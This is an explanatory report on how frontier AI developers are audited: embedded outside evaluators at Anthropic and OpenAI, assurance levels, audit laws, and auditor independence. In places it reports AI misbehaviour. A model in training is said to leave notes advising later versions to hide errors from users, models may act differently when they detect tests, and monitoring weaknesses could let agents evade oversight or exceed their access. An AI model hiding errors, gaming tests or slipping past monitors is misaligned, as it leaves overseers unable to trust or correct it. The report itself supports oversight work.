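A company can also have its own internal auditors, who test its controls and report to its board so that the managers whose work they examine can't easily suppress a finding. Their head, usually called the chief audit executive, proposes what to test, and the board approves the plan. This arrangement is standard at listed companies and banks, but AI developers' frameworks rarely provide for it.

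*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out the main choices for a developer that wants to create an internal audit function. It is a design proposal and doesn't report results from any AI company.

Auditors could examine the models (whether the danger tests reflect what a model can do), the systems around them (whether monitoring would catch a break-in) or governance (who can approve or stop a release). Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but good governance on paper can hide technical failures. The paper's example is the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known flaws in its software.

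The sign-off rule involves all three layers. The reviewer's authority is a matter of governance, the lock is part of the system, and her judgement depends on the quality of the tests of the model. An auditor who looked at only one layer would get an incomplete answer. Audits this thorough take a lot of work. An illustrative plan in the paper allows 100 days to audit tests of hacking ability, 100 for the filters that block dangerous output, and 80 for incident response, which adds up to more than a year's work for one person.

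A developer also has to decide who does the audits. Its own employees know the company and can see secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust them. Employees also shouldn't audit controls they recently helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but the developer would have to share more secrets with people who know less about its technology. The paper favours keeping an internal chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. Developers can change their approach later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from fully outsourced audits to a largely internal team between 2018 and 2024.

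Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to a figure the paper cites, so about three releases could pass between annual audits. The paper suggests auditing the riskiest areas more often after serious incidents, and doing quick reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected problem appears. Auditing everything every quarter would take reviewers away from the work the auditors are supposed to check.

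Some tests can run continuously. A program could compare the sign-off log with the access records every hour and alert the auditors whenever someone uses a model before the reviewer has signed. The program couldn't judge the quality of the reviewer's reasoning, so people would still have to re-perform some reviews. The auditors would report their findings to the board, which could withhold them from everyone outside the company.

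## Outside evaluators working inside AI developers

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, with access to its systems, documents and staff. Unlike internal auditors, they can usually publish at least some of their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in autumn 2026. Each company chose its evaluators and negotiated terms with them. The terms differ in what the evaluators can see and whom they can talk to.

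### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Auditors at the lowest level depend heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
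| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment |
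| AAL-3 (high) | Years | All models in full; internal messages about safety; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the computing infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

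To check the rule that a reviewer must sign off on a model before internal use, AAL-1 auditors could read the rule and ask a few key people who reports to whom. They would not learn whether anyone follows it. AAL-2 auditors would also read release checklists and decision records, and ask staff in several departments how decisions are made in practice. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would probably notice that the reviewer had lost her analysts.

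The higher levels also reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. For example, a developer's public chatbot may have good safeguards while an internal research model with wider permissions has few, or the developer may loosen a filter a week after the audit. The proposal therefore has auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models, and recheck the parts that change faster more often.

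Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though they call their uncertainty very high. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing practice in December 2025, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers, much as a customer can. Few looked at governance or safety culture. One of the first reviews to reach AAL-1 was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could become feasible by mid-2026 and the two highest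 levels possibly in 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits.

Developers have described a narrower role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the industry body's member companies and lists three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can also test a model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards, or supply expertise or labour the developer lacks, for instance in biology.

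The Forum's account does not cover wider auditing practices. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, which protects trade secrets, but an assessor who gets only what a planned test requires is unlikely to find a problem nobody anticipated. It is also hard to judge a developer's capacity from a list of its outside partners, because it may have hired them to do work its own team could not do.

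The Forum acknowledges that checking a developer's reasoning from its documents has limits. The documents describe how the safeguards are meant to work, so reviewers learn little from them about how the safeguards perform under stress. In auditors' terms, such a review assesses design effectiveness but not operating effectiveness.

### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, has the most detailed public terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

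| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about agreed models and periods |
| Access | Office, company laptops and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Relevant code, data, training records, monitoring systems and unreleased models |
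| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
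| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with Apollo free to explain how redactions affect them |

In both cases the evaluators can comment publicly on what the company removed. OpenAI also agreed not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But if a company removes the evidence for a conclusion, readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

METR's position at Anthropic most resembles AAL-2. It can't be AAL-3, since auditors at that level may examine anything and Anthropic has put its model architecture off limits. Apollo will see some of the kinds of evidence an AAL-2 auditor would, but only for four claims, whereas AAL-2 also covers the company's practices more broadly. The level also depends on what the evaluators do with their access, and neither team had published results from these arrangements when the companies announced them.

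METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme at Anthropic. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the bottom tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterward. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

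According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says an evaluator of the most advanced models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. SecureBio's review falls short of that standard on freedom to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives owning shares in the developer or taking its funding as examples of what would compromise independence. METR has other funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

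The terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

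Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm has an interest in demand for testing, but his concern about staffing is sound. Six people can investigate only a few controls thoroughly, so a lack of reported problems elsewhere would be very weak evidence that the other controls work.

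The other three agreements at OpenAI are narrower or less defined. METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and strengthening the behaviour that earns a reward. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the company's monitoring.

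Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will help monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Forum's terms, it would be supplementation more than independent confirmation.

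### The dispute over Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

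If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

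OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he takes the announcement's failure to mention Altman's pledge as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He still welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, as valuable work with credible partners.

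The critics are right that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised, because an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague about work. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so they may still come to match his promise, but it has not published a date for the next phase.

The companies are cautious because they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. These risks are a better argument for controlling documents than for choosing interviewees, given that OpenAI is already willing to show assessors source code and unreleased models. An open-ended conversation could still turn to projects unrelated to the assessment, which might justify some limits, but would not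 obviously justify a list of interviewees that OpenAI draws up itself.

### Apollo's four claims

The claim that a developer's controls work is hard to test because almost any evidence can be made to fit it. Apollo and OpenAI have replaced it with four narrower claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developer's intentions.

The first claim is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get records of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards. Apollo could search these records for episodes in which a model hid a mistake or dodged a check and still earned a high reward. It could also look into OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide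 errors from users.

The second claim is that strong tests do not provoke subversion. Apollo can check this by trying to provoke it, but a failure to do so may only mean that the tests were weak. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI also showed that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To check this, Apollo would examine the models' ordinary work, which largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim, but proving it is much harder because Apollo would need complete records and a way to recognise an attempt in them.

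The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring software can scan it for signs of trouble. If a model can plan something harmful without revealing it in that written reasoning, a clean record of internal use is poor evidence of good behaviour.

The strength of a clean record as evidence depends heavily on the monitors' detection rate. If models make n attempts and the monitors detect each one independently with probability d, the chance that they flag none is (1 − d)^n. With a detection rate of 90%, the monitors would miss two attempts only 1% of the time, so a clean record would rule out two or more attempts with 95% confidence. With a rate of 20%, they would miss all of 13 attempts about 5.5% of the time, so Apollo could not rule out even 13 attempts at that confidence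 level. If every attempt used the same trick, the monitors might miss them all, and a clean record would be even weaker evidence.

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and both will list the questions it could not assess. Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, or six per claim if divided evenly. The answers will apply only to the agreed models and periods, so a model that OpenAI trains the following month would need a new assessment.

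Even if all four claims hold, how much the monitors cover and how quickly people respond remain untested, so a company could meet all four and still leave an alert unread over a weekend.

### What outside reviews have found

METR had been checking the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before it got employee-like access. For its review of the 2025 pilot report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of the February 2026 report. It drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

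Such a review helps readers most where they cannot see the evidence. Readers don't know what the five missing passages contain, but METR can judge whether they undermine the conclusion. However, much of the evidence comes from the company, and a review of selected documents and answers can miss anything nobody thought to ask about.

In a later report on Anthropic, dated 5 November, METR examined how the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR describes the acceleration as significant and says the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Some people in the field responded with calls for regulation. The finding concerns the pace of development and does not establish whether Anthropic's controls are keeping up.

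METR has also tried to assess several companies together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This should make it harder for a company to escape scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model in-house. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers cannot assume the public report contains everything important.

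The clearest test of a control took place at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reviewed the company's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permitted access. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

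The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. Both researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, but they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

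OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they expect future reviews to be more transparent. In three weeks, two people found weaknesses that no reader of OpenAI's published framework could have found, but outsiders still can't judge how serious those weaknesses were or whether they still exist.

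The pilot is also hard to assign to an assurance level. It lasted only as long as a short AAL-1 audit, but the researchers saw internal code, which is more access than AAL-1 usually gives. When auditing a single control, depth of access may matter more than the length of the audit.

In a separate exercise that summer, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in all, or at most 18 person-days for a case involving hundreds of agents. The researchers acknowledged that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

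The investigation still gave the public a much fuller account of the attack, but later investigations may face the same limits. Evaluators who need AI to read the records of other AI also need to test how often their own tools make mistakes, and six days leaves little time for that.

### The October dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

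Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

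Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang warned that remaining employees would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside groups.

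OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company has never dismissed anyone for that. OpenAI gave no further details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

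Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. The two accounts may be compatible, because someone could break a rule about confidential information while trying to help an evaluator. Much would depend on what the rules allowed Korbak to tell METR and whether OpenAI had made that clear to him.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept the relationship and announced new work with METR about five weeks later, though on a smaller scale than METR had proposed. The effect on other employees is harder to see. An approved list might reassure the people on it that they have permission to talk, but everyone else has a new reason to stay quiet, regardless of what the three researchers did.

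### Models, controls and capacity

These exercises examine different things, and a company can describe all of them as independent assessment.

| Exercise | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Apollo's tests of OpenAI models before release | Models |
| METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A model, and failures that monitors missed |
| Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs | Models |
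| Apollo's four claims | Models and their training, with one claim about a control |
| Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests | A control |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring review | A control |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The company's reasoning about risk |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | Models, controls or practices, as METR chooses |

Testing models is the oldest of these activities. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists one from July 2026, in which Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. Such tests can show that a model needs strong controls, but not whether the developer has them. Transluce's review, however, does test a control, because a developer relies on its alignment tests to catch a bad model before anyone uses it.

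None of these exercises was mainly about administrative capacity. The monitoring review came closest to an auditor's test of a single control, but monitoring software can have flaws no matter how many people work on it. To test capacity, an evaluator would have to compare staff, hours and workload over time and check whether reviewers' objections changed any decisions.

METR is in the best position to do this at Anthropic, because its scope includes the company's practices and staff can speak to its team as they would to a colleague. If the reviewer from the earlier example worked at Anthropic, she could tell METR that she now has one afternoon for each model instead of a week, and METR could ask to compare her account with the sign-off records.

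An OpenAI employee could discuss her workload with Apollo only if she was on the approved list or OpenAI had become involved first. Her workload also had to bear on one of the four claims. Apollo could then publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. This rule is sensible because one employee's impression may be wrong. But evidence about capacity often begins with such an impression, and the company holds the records that would confirm it. If OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

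## Who appoints, pays and checks the auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to let in, and no law required them to let in any. From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Other governments have also written rules on outside checks, but the developer picks the auditor under all of them.

### What each instrument requires

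Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an outsider audit their compliance with the Act once a year. They then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

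The Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill as passed by the Senate matches that summary on audits and adds detail. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must describe material deviations from the Act and assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". An auditor could use that phrase to report that a developer has appointed a risk officer but provided no analysts. This provision comes closer than any of the other rules to covering administrative capacity.

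California's SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks, but not to have anyone check them. In September 2026 the state added two laws about auditors. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks, but doesn't require any company to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering (official digest in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

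Illinois will require audits without vetting the auditors. A year later, California will start registering auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to use them.

New York first passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A proposal to add annual outside verification was still in committee, according to Smith Moses' bill tracker page, *Require Outside AI Audits*. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard (The National Law Review, 2026). The Illinois text would let a developer comply through a federal law instead, but only if that law required equivalent audits.

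The EU's Code of Practice focuses more on models than on companies' controls. Developers that sign it commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says outside assessment is required in some scenarios, while NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls it a recommendation. Both descriptions are defensible because signing the Code is voluntary.

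President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers almost in full. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them hacking other systems, and to empower an internal team to check whether the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then also assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

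The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing methods and no duty to publish. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now the companies with the most to lose from strict standards are writing them.

| Instrument | What outsiders check | Criteria | Who the auditor is | What becomes public |
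|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance and internal controls, yearly from 2028 | The Act and the developer's own framework | Competent, with no financial interest; the developer chooses | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | None | None | The developer's framework |
| California SB 813 | Whatever a willing client asks for | The auditor's own methods, disclosed to the state | Designated by the state | Designation criteria |
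| California AB 1405 | No audit required | None for developers | Registered with the state from 2029 | Details of registered auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None | None | The developer's framework |
| EU Code of Practice | The riskiest models, with exceptions | The Code's standards for evaluations | Qualified and independent; the developer chooses | Little, as reports go to the AI Office |
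| White House Accord | Controls, monitoring and detection | Whether they operate "as intended" | An "auditor or evaluator" the company chooses | Nothing required |

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, or whether its controls are good enough to keep the risk acceptably low. Illinois mainly requires the first kind of check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. One subject is its review of whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The auditor can confirm that this review took place, but the developer decides what counts as adequate. The law firm Akerman compares the arrangement to securities law, in which companies must disclose the facts and buyers must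 judge them.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks can reward vaguer ones. Suppose two developers each have 46 models in internal use, and at each company six of them skipped review. The first company's framework requires a named reviewer to sign off every model before internal use. The second's requires review "as appropriate" before significant internal use. For the same conduct, the auditor would have to report six deviations at the first company, which could then face a fine, and might report none at the second.

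Adding promises is risky too. If a developer makes m promises that an auditor can check, and has a chance q of breaking each one in a given year, its chance of a clean report is

(1 − q)^m

assuming the breaches are independent. If q is 5%, a company with ten such promises has a 60% chance of a clean report and a company with 40 has a 13% chance. The second company could raise its chance to 60% by rewording 30 of its promises so that nobody can tell whether it has kept them.

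SaferAI's marks create the opposite incentive, but a low mark costs a developer nothing directly. Illinois, by contrast, can fine a developer up to $1 million the first time it breaks its own framework and up to $3 million each time after that.

Auditors could refuse to assess vague wording. American accountants' standards for this kind of work require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, so an accountant who cannot measure whether a developer acted "as appropriate" should decline to give an opinion on it. The Illinois text requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which arguably imposes the same rule. The developer could still look for another auditor who reads the wording more generously.

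An audit of adequacy would remove the reward for vagueness, because the auditor would judge both companies by the six unreviewed models. But someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers' own frameworks don't fully settle that question, and private auditors have no mandate to decide it for the public.

A narrower version avoids much of this difficulty. The auditor can accept a given aim, such as preventing any dangerous model from running without review, and judge whether the controls would achieve it. Financial auditors call this a test of design effectiveness. It would reveal the separate group of computers that the lock doesn't cover.

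The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the verification organisations in an earlier version of SB 813 as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a model went beyond minimum compliance. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments of 24 August 2026 that removed a planned standards commission and the requirement that the state develop minimum and advanced safety standards. The law still defines these organisations by their skill in assessing risk, but the state will not write a safety standard for them to apply.

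### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should appoint and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily had to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited the plant, measured its emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size, and left the old system in place for one of them. For the other, they changed several things at once:

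- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

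Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were false.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. These firms could measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to, so a lack of skill or equipment cannot explain most of the false reports.

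Emissions from plants in the treated group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could order a plant to close.

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also lasted only two years, and auditors and plants might have found new ways to collude given more time. But the researchers measured both false reports and actual pollution against a proper comparison group, so the experiment is far stronger evidence than anything available on AI audits.

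### What carries over to AI developers

Illinois and California both forbid developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the findings. That rule alone would probably have done little in Gujarat, where auditors had a reason to please the plants they audited because they wanted to be hired again.

The pressure to avoid offending clients is worse in a small market. If all clients pay the same, an auditor that offends one of them risks 1% of its income if it has 100 clients, but 20% if it has five. According to the National Law Review, the Illinois Act is likely to cover only a handful of developers at first, so a specialist auditor would almost inevitably depend on each of them. A central pool would help no matter how few clients there were.

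Random assignment works less well in a small market because it requires a list of auditors who could each take on any client. If four auditors are qualified but two already work for a developer, only the other two can be drawn for that developer's audit. If auditors also have to rotate, the developer will know who is coming next.

Back-checks would work for controls that leave records. A second expert could recount the models in internal use or repeat a reviewer's assessment, as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated a measurement. But the Gujarat staff were measuring a physical quantity against a legal limit, and with hundreds of plants they could work out how often each auditor was wrong. An AI auditor might have one client a year, and two competent experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

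An AI auditor also depends on the developer for access to its models. In a disclosure cited by NPR, METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with their non-public models and uses their computing power for free. Paying METR from a central pool would not remove that incentive. A legal right of access would reduce the dependence, and Illinois provides one, but only for auditing compliance with the Act.

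Accurate reports led to cleaner air in Gujarat, presumably because a regulator could act on them. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody outside the company can penalise it for ignoring an unfavourable report.

### Who could do the audits

*Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (Korea Times, 2026), a column first published in the Chicago Tribune, argues that Illinois has called for a profession that does not exist. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety, but there is no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who wrote the column, co-founded a company that offers AI assurance and so have a commercial interest in this market, but the gap they describe is real.

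Several kinds of organization are candidates to audit AI developers. The large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a set of controls but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they mostly test models, and many have research ties to developers. Standards bodies can supply methods but don't sign audits.

The column also claims that the Act forbids auditors with such research ties, but the Act bars only a "financial interest" by either party in the other and doesn't define the term. The term could be read to exclude METR because of the free computing power, or to allow almost any relationship short of owning shares.

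It can also be unclear whether commercial firms are independent. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would have employee-like access, but NPR found that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while it overlooked wrongdoing there. That doesn't show that Accenture will do the same, but a clear rule on independence would cover relationships like the one between Accenture and Anthropic.

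Audits are probably limited less by money than by the number of people who can judge a developer's evidence. METR's funders committed about $71 million in six months. Brundage and colleagues give $1 million as the minimum for an audit at their second level of assurance, so the money would pay for around 70 of these if METR did nothing else. If six developers each needed a full-time team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 qualified people, whom the developers are also competing to hire.

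Evaluators already have too little time for work narrower than an audit of internal controls. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to spend five business days evaluating OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

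Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress cited this shortage in opposing the Illinois bill, arguing that an audit duty was premature without certified auditors, methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the argument weak because the audits don't begin until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available to build the expertise at roughly a year and a half.

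That is enough time to write audit procedures and train accountants in the basics, but probably not to train many people who can tell whether a test for biological weapons risk was too easy. The first Illinois audits are therefore likely to be better at checking records than at repeating technical reviews. Checking records is still useful, because an auditor who isn't an AI researcher can notice that six models are missing from a log. A requirement also gives people a reason to enter the profession, since few would train for voluntary audits.

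### Proposals for appointing and paying auditors

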